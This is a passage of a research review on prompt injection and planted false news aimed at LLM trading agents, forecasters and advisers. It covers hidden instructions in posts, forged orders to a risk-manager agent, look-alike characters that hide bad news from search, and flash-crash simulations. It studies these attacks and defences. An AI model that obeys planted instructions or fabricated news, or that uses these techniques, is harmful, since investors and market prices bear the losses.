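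The content of the planted text probably matters as well. Na and colleagues wrote instructions for the analyst on which evidence to stress and what to recommend, while Wang and Saxena adapted general-purpose instructions and labeled them as adversarial. Their invented news also differed. The example articles that Na and colleagues give are about quarterly earnings. In Wang and Saxena's event test, false reports of weak earnings changed only 22% of decisions, far fewer than a false story about a chief executive's arrest.

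These differences suggest that the team of agents in Na and colleagues' study weakened the false news and that the study's planted instructions were better written. Neither study can confirm this, because Na and colleagues always put invented news in articles and instructions in social media posts, so any difference between the two attacks could come from which analyst agent read them.

A shared test would send false reports and instructions through both channels, to a single agent and to a team that uses the same model, for a total of eight conditions. Each false report would need a matching instruction aimed at the same action. Both would have to be unlabeled and refined with equal effort. The researchers would also have to repeat the clean runs, add neutral text of the same length as a control, and report both the targeted rate and the any-change rate. They would need at least two models,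 and enough trading days for the clean decisions to include BUY, HOLD and SELL.

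## Evidence on filings, reports and investment recommendations

Investors also use language models to read long documents and get advice, but there is less evidence that planted text can corrupt this work than there is for trades. Rizvani and colleagues, Na and colleagues, and Wang and Saxena planted text in news or social media posts, but none tested an altered company filing. The ChameleonAttack experiment on FinRobot, a research assistant, measured the assistant's accuracy but not its recommendations. The closest evidence comes from work on search engines, falsified accounts, and programs that forecast events from news.

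### Attacks on the figures in an annual report

A US company's annual report to the SEC, or 10-K, is typically 100 to 300 pages long, according to *Enhancing Financial Report Question-Answering* (2026), which describes a program that answers questions about these reports. The program uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that it first searches for relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them, so a passage that the search misses cannot influence the answer.

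A company is the most obvious attacker because it writes its own annual report, though outsiders have also filed false takeover offers on EDGAR. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025) studies a company in financial distress that changes the figures in its 10-K to mislead two models at once. Investors use one model to decide whether to buy shares or offer better loan terms, and regulators use the other to decide whether to investigate the company for fraud. Earlier attack methods fail because the two models' outputs differ in scale by orders of magnitude, so the paper introduces a method for misleading both models together.

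Both models rely largely on financial ratios calculated from the accounts. The attack is therefore accounting fraud tuned to deceive software, and it doesn't show how a language model would respond to altered wording. A false profit figure can also mislead people, so the attack doesn't depend on a gap between what people see and what the software processes.

### Hiding bad news from search software

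*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) conjectures that a company could hide bad news in its filings from analysts' search software. For example, it could insert invisible characters into the word "lawsuit" or replace some of the letters with look-alikes. An analyst who opened the filing would see nothing odd, but a search for "lawsuit" might not find the passage.

Boucher and colleagues suggest the idea only as a possible application and did not test it. They searched Google for "The meaning of life" and got about 990 million results. The same phrase with 250 invisible characters returned none. They altered the search query, but a company would have to alter the document. A later study by Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, *Boosting Big Brother*, is closer to the company's situation. It reports that unusual text encodings let an attacker control the results of specific searches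 on Google, Bing and an open-source search engine. Analysts' tools may process text differently from these general search engines.

Boucher and colleagues also attacked text classifiers, making up to five changes to each passage. The best technique made a program that identifies names assign the attacker's chosen label in 90.2% of attempts, and it worked on an emotion classifier in 79.2%. However, the attacker could query each program repeatedly to find changes that worked. A company could do the same with public software, but perhaps not with an analyst's private tool. Invisible characters had no effect on either program, so the successful attacks used other techniques, such as look-alike letters.

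A language model that receives the altered passage may still understand it. In Rizvani and colleagues' headline test, o3 handled look-alike letters well, while most of the other models did much worse. The bigger risk may be that a search step fails to retrieve the passage for the model. Even then, the same bad news might appear elsewhere in the filing or in the press. The trick also works only if the filing system and any service that copies the filing preserve the unusual characters, and Boucher and colleagues did not test whether they do. A company that tried it would leave the evidence in a public document under its own name.

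### Companies that write for machine readers

Companies already adapt their filings to software in lawful ways. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied about 360,000 annual and quarterly reports from 2003 to 2016. They counted a download in EDGAR's logs as a machine download if it came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that downloaded filings from more than 50 companies that day. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. This measure is an upper limit on machine reading, because a program may download a filing without analyzing it.

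Companies that could expect more machine downloads wrote filings that were easier for software to process. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24-standard-deviation increase in machine readability. Other downloads had no meaningful relationship with machine readability, which suggests that companies were not simply responding to greater interest from readers in general.

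Cao and colleagues used the publication of a new word list as a natural experiment to test whether companies also changed their wording. Programs had often measured the tone of a filing by counting negative words from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, which became a leading tool for trading firms and academics. A company writing for these programs would start avoiding the words on the new list after 2011, but would have no new reason to avoid the Harvard words.

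The filings followed this pattern. Until 2010, the gap between the two measures of tone moved in parallel for the third of companies with the most machine downloads and the third with the fewest. After 2011, the most-downloaded third used fewer words from the new list relative to the other group, with no similar change for the Harvard words. A general shift toward optimism would probably have reduced both kinds of word, so writing for machines is the better explanation. Cao, Jiang and colleagues' 2023 version adds the 2018 arrival of the language model BERT as a second such event. It also finds a stronger relationship among companies that need outside finance or face less risk of lawsuits.

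The researchers also used software to analyze managers' voices on earnings calls. Managers of companies with more machine readers sounded more positive and excited. This finding doesn't show that anyone has manipulated a language model through a call transcript.

Choosing a milder word is not an attack if the filing still states the facts and people can read the same text as the software. Companies have long chosen words to make a good impression on human investors. An attacker invents a fact, gives the model an instruction, or shows machines different text from what people see. The boundary is not always clear, because careful wording can also mislead. Cao, Jiang and colleagues name manipulation as a possible outcome in a summary for a Columbia Law School blog. Their findings show that companies have a motive to influence machine readers and that they act on it. But the main test concerns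 programs that count words, and a synonym may have less effect on a language model that reads whole sentences.

### False articles in a forecaster's news

Forecasting programs provide more relevant evidence on investment advice. They search the news and use a language model to answer a question, such as how much a share price will change over the next five days. Like a recommendation, their output is a judgment with a written explanation, and it doesn't automatically trigger a trade.

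In Lu's experiment, described earlier, the forecasting program scored each article it found from 1 to 6 for relevance, summarized the best ones and took the median of five forecasts. Planted articles scored 5.8 on average and genuine ones 3.4, because the attacker had written the planted ones with the forecasting question in mind. In one case, five false articles raised the forecast probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%.

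Selecting articles more strictly made the program easier to mislead. One version kept up to ten articles, of which an average of 4.1 were planted. A stricter version kept only the five most relevant, of which an average of 3.7 were planted. The stricter version made better forecasts when there was no attack. It also told the model to be skeptical of claims with a single source, but five planted articles can look like five separate sources.

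In Lu's test, adding five neutral articles with no false content pushed 30% of the less strict version's low forecasts above 50%. The 56% success rate for a single planted article comes from the same version and does not subtract any effect of simply adding an article, so it overstates the influence of the false claims.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested newer, larger models and asked them directly about investments. Their 183 stock questions covered returns over one or five days and the difference in return between two stocks. For each question, a language model wrote a news article about an invented event that favored one direction, without giving a price or a forecast. The researchers placed this article first among the five passages that the forecasting model read.

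The false article reversed an average of 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way across Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The rate was 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 97% for Grok 4.20. Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, since 17% of forecasts reversed when the researchers repeated the clean run. Many forecasts were close to zero, so a small change could turn a predicted gain into a predicted loss.

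A second measure avoids this problem by ignoring predicted moves too small to act on. By this measure, the false article changed 64% of decisions, compared with 22% for a genuine article in the same position. The invented event therefore seems to account for about two-thirds of the effect, and the arrival of any new article for the rest.

Zhang and Stadie kept a stock article only if it moved a separate screening model in the intended direction, so the articles were not a random sample of false news. A real attacker could screen articles the same way, but a carelessly written hoax would probably succeed less often.

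### Whether the search finds the false article

In a second test, Zhang and Stadie added each false article to a news archive and let the forecasting programs search for themselves. They compared a simpler program, which searches once, with two systems they rebuilt from published descriptions. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, has ten agents that search and forecast separately and a supervisor that reviews their work. The Grok system, from xAI, averages eight independent forecasts. The table shows the results for stocks.

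| System | Reversed when given the article | Searches that found the article | Reversed when the system searched for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 80% | 17% | 33% |
| AIA Forecaster | 54% | 88% | 33% |
| Grok system | 93% | 90% | 41% |

Most of the single-search program's 33% is noise, because about 20% of its forecasts reversed even when it did not find the article. The larger systems nearly always found it because their agents phrase their searches differently. Once found, the article had less influence in the AIA Forecaster, mainly because each agent read it among about 22 passages instead of five. Averaging the ten agents' forecasts added little protection. The benefit also depended on the model, since running the AIA Forecaster on Grok 4.20 raised the share of forecasts reversed by a supplied article from 54% to 96%.

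Zhang and Stadie conclude that the systems people use are the most exposed. The stock results support this only weakly, because the AIA Forecaster reversed its forecasts no more often than the single-search program did. The evidence from political questions is stronger. The AIA Forecaster reversed 63% of its forecasts on these questions and the Grok system reversed 74%, compared with 31% for the single-search program.

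The high discovery rates may not carry over to the open web. Each stock archive held only about 3,000 passages, and ten AIA agents could together read up to 220 of them. Such a thorough search of a small archive is likely to find an article about the right company. But a large archive alone offers little protection. Searches of Lu's far larger collection found planted articles 84% of the time. However, Lu's program shortlisted 20 articles, while Zhang and Stadie's single-search program read only five passages. Many of Lu's questions may also have had little genuine coverage to compete with the planted articles.

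Zhang and Stadie did not test the live web, because that would have meant publishing false financial news. In a February 2026 test, a journalist published a false web page, and chatbots repeated its claims. This shows that a stranger's page can affect the answers of chatbots in public use, which the archive experiments could not show. It does not show that they would change an investment recommendation, and a false page about a large company would have to compete with many genuine ones.

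### Why the publisher's name made no difference

Lu labeled the same planted articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets that appeared most often in the collection. The articles raised the average forecast by 21.5, 21.2 and 21.4 percentage points respectively, so the label had no visible effect. By contrast, when Wang and Saxena removed the source from a false arrest report, their trading agent stopped reacting to it.

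The two tests changed different things. Lu changed the publisher's label but not the article's text, and the model that wrote the articles had instructions to include quotes from named officials and precise figures, the kind of credibility signals that Wang and Saxena removed. Lu's forecasting model also worked from bullet-point summaries, and the published instructions for writing them don't mention the publisher, so the label may never have reached that model. Lu's result is good evidence that this program ignored publishers, but weaker evidence that a language model would ignore a publisher's name in its prompt.

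Zhang and Stadie found that a model can flag weak sourcing without this changing the result, though they did not vary the publisher. In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor flagged that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. The supervisor can replace the agents' average forecast only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs when the researchers supplied the article, so these flags usually had no effect on the forecast.

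### How a bad recommendation differs from a bad trade

A person who receives a recommendation can check it before acting, and the written explanation may help. When Zhang and Stadie gave the article to the single-search program, it cited the invented event as the reason for 95% of its forecasts, so a client who read the explanation would know which claim to look up. If bad news were hidden in a filing, the recommendation would omit it, and the client would have no such clue.

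Other warning signs are less dependable. When given two false articles that pointed in opposite directions, the single-search program predicted a move large enough to act on in 69% of cases, compared with 32% without the articles. Its explanations mentioned the conflict 83% of the time, but none expressed doubt about the direction of the move.

A client who looked only at the adviser's average accuracy would not notice the attack either. Programs that ran only one search predicted the right direction 48% of the time without an attack and 52% with one. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the false article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. The attacker guessed right about half the time, so these effects canceled out in the average.

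Longer-term advice seems less vulnerable. In a separate set of stock questions, a supplied false article reversed 72% of single-search forecasts for the next seven days but 54% for the next 30. Neither Lu nor Zhang and Stadie asked people to act on the forecasts, so their results don't show how many bad recommendations a client would catch.

A misled adviser can affect many accounts, whereas a misled trading agent can lose only what its own account can invest. Suppose that a research service sends 1,000 clients a note based on a false article, and 5% of them act on it without checking. The article has caused 50 trades, even though every client was free to refuse. The risk is lower if the service runs a new search for each client instead of sending everyone the same note, because some searches may miss the article.

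## What a changed decision costs, and what many agents could do to a price

When planted text changes a trade, the agent's owner may lose money, the attacker may make money, and the market price may move. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a single small account can lose money without moving a large company's share price.

### Two months of false news

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena estimated the owner's loss by running their GPT-4o-mini trader on two months of real prices for six stocks, again with $10,000 of the owner's money. The agent used only information available at each day's close, and its orders went through at the next open.

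A single false report made little difference. The owner ended up $30 better off on average after bullish news and $125 better off after bearish news. The researchers then planted false news throughout the period. The bullish campaign attributed one conclusion to several sources, and the bearish campaign reported the chief executive's arrest. The table shows how each campaign changed the final balance and the maximum drawdown, compared with a run without planted text.

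| Stock | Bullish: balance | Bullish: drawdown (points) | Bearish: balance | Bearish: drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 | +$45 | −1.5 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 | $0 | 0.0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | +6.5 | −$783 | −4.5 |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 | +$353 | −5.6 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 | −$799 | −8.1 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 | −$670 | −4.7 |
| **Average** | **+$1,309** | **+7.9** | **−$309** | **−4.1** |

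The average gain from the bullish campaign depends heavily on Micron, a memory-chip maker, and falls to $590 without it. Wang and Saxena say prices rose during the period, but the S&P 500 gained only 0.6%, so a different choice of stocks could easily have turned the gain into a loss.

The owner also took on more risk. With Microsoft, the account finished $503 ahead, but its drawdown, the worst fall along the way, was 16.7 points deeper. The bearish campaign instead reduced both the average balance and the drawdown because it kept the agent out of the market.

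Sustained campaigns like these would be hard to carry out. A company would deny the first report of an arrest, and few readers would believe the same news for two months. In the backtest, no one denies the false reports, and they always reach the agent.

### Why control is not the same as harm

An attacker who controls an agent's decision chooses its position but not how the price moves next. If a false report contains no information about the future price, the resulting trade is as likely to help the agent's owner as to hurt them. On average, the owner loses only the cost of trading, though they also bear a risk they did not choose.

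The expected loss is larger if the agent's own decisions were good, because the attack replaces a good trade with an arbitrary one. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) gives reason to doubt that agents' decisions are usually good. Beta is the return an investor gets from moving with the market, and alpha is any return beyond that. The stocks picked by the agents in that study did no better than random choices from the same sector, and the agents earned as much without headlines as with them. An agent has less to lose from a false headline if headlines don't normally help it. Rizvani and colleagues' program, by contrast, earned much more with headlines than without them, which may be one reason altering a single day's headlines lowered its return by 3 to 4 points on average.

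### The value of one changed decision

Na and colleagues estimated the value of each changed decision using a simulated $100,000 account that traded a single asset. On BUY, the account invests all its cash. On SELL, it sells everything it holds. It cannot take a short position. The researchers simulated the whole quarter with the agent team's clean decisions, then again with one day's decision replaced by the one made under attack. The difference in the final balance is the value of that changed decision. Attempts that failed to change the decision count as zero in the average.

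| Attack | Decisions changed | Average effect per attempt | Median effect of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged order to the risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Researcher told to argue for the target | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Hidden instructions in posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| Invented articles | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Trader told to do the opposite | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The zeros follow from the account's rules. Changing HOLD to BUY has no effect if all the account's cash is already in the stock, and changing HOLD to SELL has no effect if the account is already in cash. Even when an attack changes the account's position, the change may be brief. If the attack makes the team sell on Monday and its clean decision on Tuesday is BUY, the account misses only one day's price movement.

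Success rates are therefore a poor guide to losses. Dividing the average effect by the success rate gives a rough cost of $44 for each decision changed by the forged order and $112 for each one changed by hidden instructions. These averages combine attacks aimed at BUY with attacks aimed at SELL. In a rising or falling market, the two tend to have opposite effects, so the averages may hide larger losses in one direction.

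The backtest also leaves out commissions and slippage (the difference between the price a trader expects and the price they get). An unnecessary trade incurs these costs whatever the price does next.

Na and colleagues also measured how sustained attacks aimed at a BUY decision affected their teams of three analysts. The next table shows each GPT-4.1 team's return minus the return from buying the same asset at the start and holding it, in percentage points averaged over five assets.

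| How the team decides | No attack | Invented articles | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | +12.27 | +0.27 | −0.11 |
| Hybrid | +6.31 | +3.10 | −0.15 |
| Central agent | +5.37 | +1.37 | +3.92 |
| Chain | +4.62 | −0.40 | +0.29 |

The voting team lost about 12 points, far more than one would expect from any single changed decision. But this loss may be a poor measure of the team's skill. An account that can only be fully invested or in cash beats a buy-and-hold investor only by being in cash while the price falls. Without an attack, the voting team chose HOLD on 293 of 305 occasions and SELL only once, so most of its advantage must have come from the time before it first bought each asset. Attacks that made it buy earlier brought its return close to that of buy-and-hold. In a rising market, the same attacks would probably have raised its return.

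### How far one order moves a price

Many models of trading assume that the price moves in proportion to the size of an order:

price move = λ × order size

λ, which economists call Kyle's lambda, is larger for thinly traded stocks, where an order of a given size moves the price further. Wang and Saxena take λ to be around 10⁻⁷ for such a stock. They estimate slippage of $5 to $20 on an agent's order of about $16,000, roughly the amount each bullish message made their agent trade.

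The estimate is hard to check because the paper gives the units of λ as "$/share-impact", which leaves unclear how to measure the order or the price move. For a $16,000 order at $100 a share, or 160 shares, the three possible readings give very different results.

| Meaning of λ = 10⁻⁷ | Price move per share | Slippage at the final price |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars per share traded | $0.000016 | $0.003 |
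| Dollars per dollar traded | $0.0016 | $0.26 |
| Fraction of the price per dollar traded | $0.16 (0.16%) | $26 |

Only the last reading comes close to the published range. The $26 assumes the agent pays the final price for every share. If the price rises steadily as the order goes through, the average slippage is half that, about $13, which falls within the range. Wang and Saxena treat $20 as an upper limit for the stocks in their backtest, which are easier to trade.

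Slippage also gives a rough limit on what an attacker could earn from one agent by buying just before it does and selling at the higher price. Wang and Saxena estimate this profit at about $10 per agent but did not measure it. The attacker in their study has no money to trade with, so a better-funded trader would have to collect it. At $10 each, 1,000 agents would yield $10,000. Past hoaxers made from about $3,000 to $425,000 by taking positions that paid out when the whole market reacted.

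Multiplying $10 by the number of agents works only if they trade separately. If 10 agents trade at once, their combined order is 10 times as large and moves the price 10 times as far, so total slippage is 100 times as large. Slippage of $13 for one agent becomes about $1,300 for ten, instead of $130. The proportional rule is less believable for very large orders, since it predicts a 16% move for 100 agents and leaves out anyone who would trade against them.

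### How many agents it would take

Comparing the agents' combined orders with a stock's normal trading gives a rough sense of scale. If each agent trades $16,000, about 313 agents would reach 1% of daily turnover in a stock that trades $500 million a day, and 18,750 would reach it in one that trades $30 billion. These are illustrations with round numbers, and 1% is not a known threshold for a crash.

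No source gives the number of agents that read the same feed. The closest figure, which Wang and Saxena cite in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, is the broker Robinhood's report of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. An attack using 18,750 agents would need about an eighth of those accounts to trade the same stock in the same direction. The accounts may use different models and news sources, and many may hold far less than $16,000.

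Timing matters as much as the number of agents. The US stock market is open for 390 minutes a day, so an average four-minute period contains about 1% of daily turnover. If the 313 agents placed their orders within four minutes, those orders would equal the normal trading volume for that period, and they would all be on the same side. The same orders spread over a day would be hard to notice.

### Simulated markets with planted text

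Wang and Saxena tested this kind of concentrated selling in a simulated market. They first showed GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating a company in which the agent owned 300 shares. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all the shares.

The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one stock worth $100. Each agent owned 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, about as long as TradingAgents takes to make one. The agents did not all start at the same time. The market also contained value traders, who bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above $100. The researchers counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

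When the agents behaved like DeepSeek, the false headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, the price fell an average of 9.6%. The owners lost 5.2% compared with keeping their shares, or about $1,560 each on a $30,000 holding and $624,000 in total. This money went to whoever bought the shares cheaply. An attacker who had sold short beforehand could have taken part of it, but would have had to compete with the value traders.

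An attacker who controls agents' decisions can do harm more reliably by causing a crash like this than by changing a single trade. The agents' selling lowers the price they get for their shares, whatever happens later.

The value traders' buying offset most of the selling pressure. In this market, selling one share lowers the price by at least $0.0004. The headline reaches about 373 of the 400 agents, and selling their 112,000 shares would lower the price by about $45 if nobody bought, but the actual fall was less than a quarter of that.

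Several assumptions affect the number of agents needed for a crash:

- The market is about as deep as that of a thinly traded stock. In a market ten times deeper, a crash takes about 3,000 agents instead of 300.
- Every agent already owns the stock, so the 400 agents represent 400 current shareholders.
- All agents take four minutes between decisions. When the researchers gave each agent its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 did so in 97%.
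- The value traders know that the stock is still worth $100. Real traders could not be sure that the report was false, so they might buy less and let the price fall further.

Agents can also deepen a price fall that they did not start. When a large outside seller pushed the price down by 9.2%, 400 DeepSeek agents increased the fall to 17.3%, because the model tends to sell when a position is losing money. Luna did not sell on price changes alone and added nothing to the fall. This part of the test involved no planted text, but it suggests that a hoax that lowers the price could also lead agents that never read it to sell.

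Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, planted misleading commentary in a different simulated market. Each agent saw an estimate of a stock's true value. In every round, it read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. When LLM agents replaced all the random traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. When the commentary was generic and pointed in no consistent direction, the agents kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did.

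This experiment shows that shared misinformation can make agents distort prices they would otherwise correct. It does not show how many agents an attacker would need, because the price depended on the average order per trader, so 1,000 identical agents would have moved it no further than 10 would. At full participation, no one was left to trade against the misled agents. The comments also combined a false claim with an instruction, so the result does not separate their effects.

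### Whether agents would react alike

A crash requires many agents to make the same trade at about the same time. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena argue that this would happen because thousands of agents read the same public feeds and run on a few models, but they did not measure it. They point out that false news changed between 46% and 72% of decisions for four models from three companies, but these averages do not show whether the same post misled all four models.

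In their other study, Wang and Saxena replayed past hoaxes to the three models from the crash simulation and found that models can react differently to the same hoax. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold on the 2013 AP tweet, while Luna nearly always held, usually because the report needed confirmation. On a fake 2022 tweet about the drug maker Eli Lilly, Gemini sold in 97% of decisions, DeepSeek in 25% and Luna in none.

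Replays of old hoaxes can also make a model look more careful than it would be with a new hoax, which would not be in its training data. When the AP tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies identified the hack or called the report a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96%.

Differences between investors can also make a crash less likely. Wang and Saxena gave the simulated agents five investing styles, including a conservative retiree and a day trader. The share of runs in which 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash fell from about 92% to 4%, but 400 agents still caused one every time.

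Ross and colleagues measured similarity directly by asking seven models to trade in 64 invented scenarios. They set aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the true value, then measured how closely the remaining parts matched. If these remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the variance of the average remainder across N agents is:

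(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

As the number of agents N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero because independent errors cancel out, while the second term stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated the variance for one model at 0.021, of which 0.010, or about half, never cancels. They also found that more capable models behaved more alike, whether or not they came from the same company. That finding rests on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so it is less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

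Evidence from real trading measures how similarly agents trade, but not how planted text affects them. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied 3,505 accounts on a platform that their own research group built. The agents all ran on the same Qwen model and traded 12 minor cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days. On one day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 30% to 47% over the 21 days.

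Barton and colleagues also recorded 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. That threshold is easy to meet, because the accounts together made about 100 transactions in an average ten-minute period. The researchers note that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling, but this is weak evidence of disagreement, because a busy period is likely to contain some of each. The hour of buying is more convincing, although agents that share a model and have only 12 tokens to choose from will often pick the same one.

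Some of the similarity comes from what a platform displays. On a later platform from the same group, where most accounts used simulated money, agents saw a list of the three assets with the largest gains. They bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Agents can therefore make the same trade without reading the same news or copying one another.

The evidence that agents copy one another is mixed. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) gave some simulated traders a tendency to follow the majority. Qwen agents with this tendency switched to the popular strategy earlier, but the tendency made little difference for most of the models tested. An attacker who plants text in a shared feed doesn't need agents to copy one another, because each agent reads the false report for itself.

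In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found that agents that behave alike can also keep prices stable. They put language models into a market experiment that often produces bubbles and crashes when people take part. The models' strategies varied less than people's, but the models generally kept the price near the asset's true value and produced only small bubbles. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls the risks from correlated trading "mechanistically plausible", which is fair because the evidence still comes mainly from simulations.

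### What pushes the price back

Traders who doubt a false report can profit by buying from the agents that act on it. This arbitrage limits how far the price falls and how long it stays low. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, doubling the strength of the value traders prevented every crash with 200 agents, but none with 400. Other LLM agents could do the same as these traders if they use a different feed or a model that is less easily misled. In Ross and colleagues' market, agents with accurate information brought the price closer to the true value as their share of trading grew.

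US exchanges also pause trading in a large stock if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average for 15 seconds. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the false headline did not trigger this pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over several minutes, so the average fell along with the price. A faster fall would be more likely to trigger a pause.

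A quick denial reduces the number of agents that act on a hoax. If agents check the news at evenly spread times over a four-minute cycle, about 55% would have read the AP tweet before the first clear denial, which came 132 seconds later. The rest would have seen the tweet and the denial together. Wang and Saxena did not simulate denials, but they tested a headline that reached only half the agents. It caused no crashes with 200 agents and a crash in every run with 400. The 16 minutes before the Emulex trading halt would have given every agent on a four-minute cycle time to sell.

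## Surveys, code audits, products and incidents

Experiments and simulations usually assume that someone has trusted a language model with real money, that planted text reaches the model and that nothing blocks the resulting order. There is much less evidence on how often these assumptions hold, and it comes from a survey of finance professionals, checks of common software, an audit of published designs, brokers' descriptions of their own products and a few reported losses.

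### What finance professionals report

After their headline experiments, Rizvani and colleagues asked finance professionals whether the scenario was realistic. In September 2025 they sent private invitations to 83 people found through LinkedIn and other public sources, and 27 answered the anonymous questionnaire. Twelve of the respondents worked in asset management and eight at hedge funds. About half were quantitative researchers, who design trading models.

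Nineteen of the 27 respondents (70%) said that using AI to measure news sentiment or trade on news was at least somewhat common in their industry. Four called it rare, and two said it never happens. When asked what they themselves used AI for, or planned to, only nine chose scoring news sentiment, nine classifying headlines and nine generating trading signals. Thirteen chose summarizing research, where a model can pass on a false story but does not place an order.

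Sixteen respondents (59%) said that data vendors such as Bloomberg and Refinitiv prepare the news their models use. Ten named an in-house team and eight said the responsibility was shared, so some respondents apparently chose more than one answer. The reliance on vendors supports the researchers' decision to test headlines from Refinitiv, but it also makes their attack look harder, because someone who alters a headline on a website would have to get the change past the vendor. Vendors offer less protection against invented news. News services repeated the false Emulex and Walmart releases, and Refinitiv expressly declines in its terms of service to promise that its data is free of inaccuracies.

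Rizvani and colleagues asked how realistic it is that manipulated or malicious news would mislead an AI system and cause an incorrect trading decision. Fifteen respondents (55.6%) called this somewhat realistic, nine (33%) called it very realistic, two called it unrealistic, and one was unsure.

These percentages describe only the 27 people in the industry who replied. Rizvani and colleagues used convenience sampling, meaning they asked people they could easily reach rather than a random sample. People who already worried about AI may have been more willing to reply. Among the 83 people invited, the share who found the scenario at least somewhat realistic could be anywhere from 29%, if everyone who did not reply disagreed, to 96%, if they all agreed. The researchers decline to generalize from the survey.

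The question is also limited to plausibility, and a larger sample would not fix that. A risk manager can find an attack realistic without having seen one. The question covers every kind of manipulated news, from a hoax tweet to invisible text, so the answers do not show that professionals fear the two attacks the researchers tested. It would be more informative to ask whether a firm has ever found manipulated text in its news feed and whether a trade followed.

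### Software that passes altered text along

Altered text can mislead a model only if no earlier step removes it. Rizvani and colleagues checked Scrapy, BeautifulSoup, Cheerio and newspaper3k, four code libraries that programmers use to collect text from web pages. By default, none of them normalizes Unicode, the standard that gives every character its own number, so look-alike letters pass through unchanged. Only newspaper3k strips hidden text from a page.

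The researchers blame programmers who use the libraries' output without considering whether the source is trustworthy, rather than the libraries, whose job is to deliver a page's code as it is. Switching on standard Unicode normalization would not be enough to stop look-alike letters, because it merges different encodings of the same character but treats the Latin A and the Cyrillic А as separate letters. A program needs an additional step to match them.

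Rizvani and colleagues also judged three trading platforms, Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB, to be vulnerable because they do little to clean incoming web data. The researchers warned the platforms' maintainers in September 2025.

A missing cleaning step is a weakness in a tool, not a demonstrated attack on someone who uses it. For an altered headline to cost a user of one of these platforms money, the user must collect news from a site that an attacker can alter and add no cleaning of their own. The model must then misread the headline, and the error must change a real order. Backtrader is a framework for backtests, in which no money is at stake. The headline experiments showed that many models misread such text, and the library checks showed that cleaning is not automatic, but neither identified a user whose live system meets all these conditions.

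The checks also have no bearing on invented news, which contains nothing for a text-cleaning program to remove.

### Fifteen published designs

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena asked whether published trading agents have any defense against false reports. They found 127 candidate papers from 2023 to 2026. Two rounds of screening left 15 designs that made trading decisions with some autonomy and were described in enough detail to assess.

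Two experts gave each design full, partial or no credit on nine criteria. Four concern whether the agent can anticipate a crash, react quickly, limit its losses and recover under market stress. The other five concern security threats, including false information, injected instructions and corrupted memory.

To get full credit for handling false information, a design has to record where a news item came from and check it against other sources before acting. In their abstract, Wang and Saxena report only that none of the 15 papers combines these two steps, but in their detailed results they report finding neither step in any of the papers.

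Eight designs still received partial credit. Six of them, including TradingAgents, received it for combining several opinions through methods such as voting, ranking or debate. For some of these the credit looks generous, because debate gave almost no protection against false news in the same researchers' team experiments. The other two received it because their inputs are curated or simulated, which limits what an outsider can plant.

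The other ratings were also low. Of the 60 ratings for market stress, 39 were no credit and none were full credit. Nine of the 75 security ratings were full credit, in each case because the design lacks the feature an attacker would exploit. For example, an agent with no long-term memory cannot have its memory poisoned.

The individual scores are less certain than they look. Wang and Saxena say their scoring rules leave no room for subjective judgment, but when they had a language model assess the designs in parallel, it disagreed with the experts on 53% of the ratings. They conclude that fine-grained scoring still needs human expertise. The disagreement may also mean that the rules are harder to apply than Wang and Saxena suggest. The result on news checks is more reliable than the scores because it depends on whether a paper describes two specific features.

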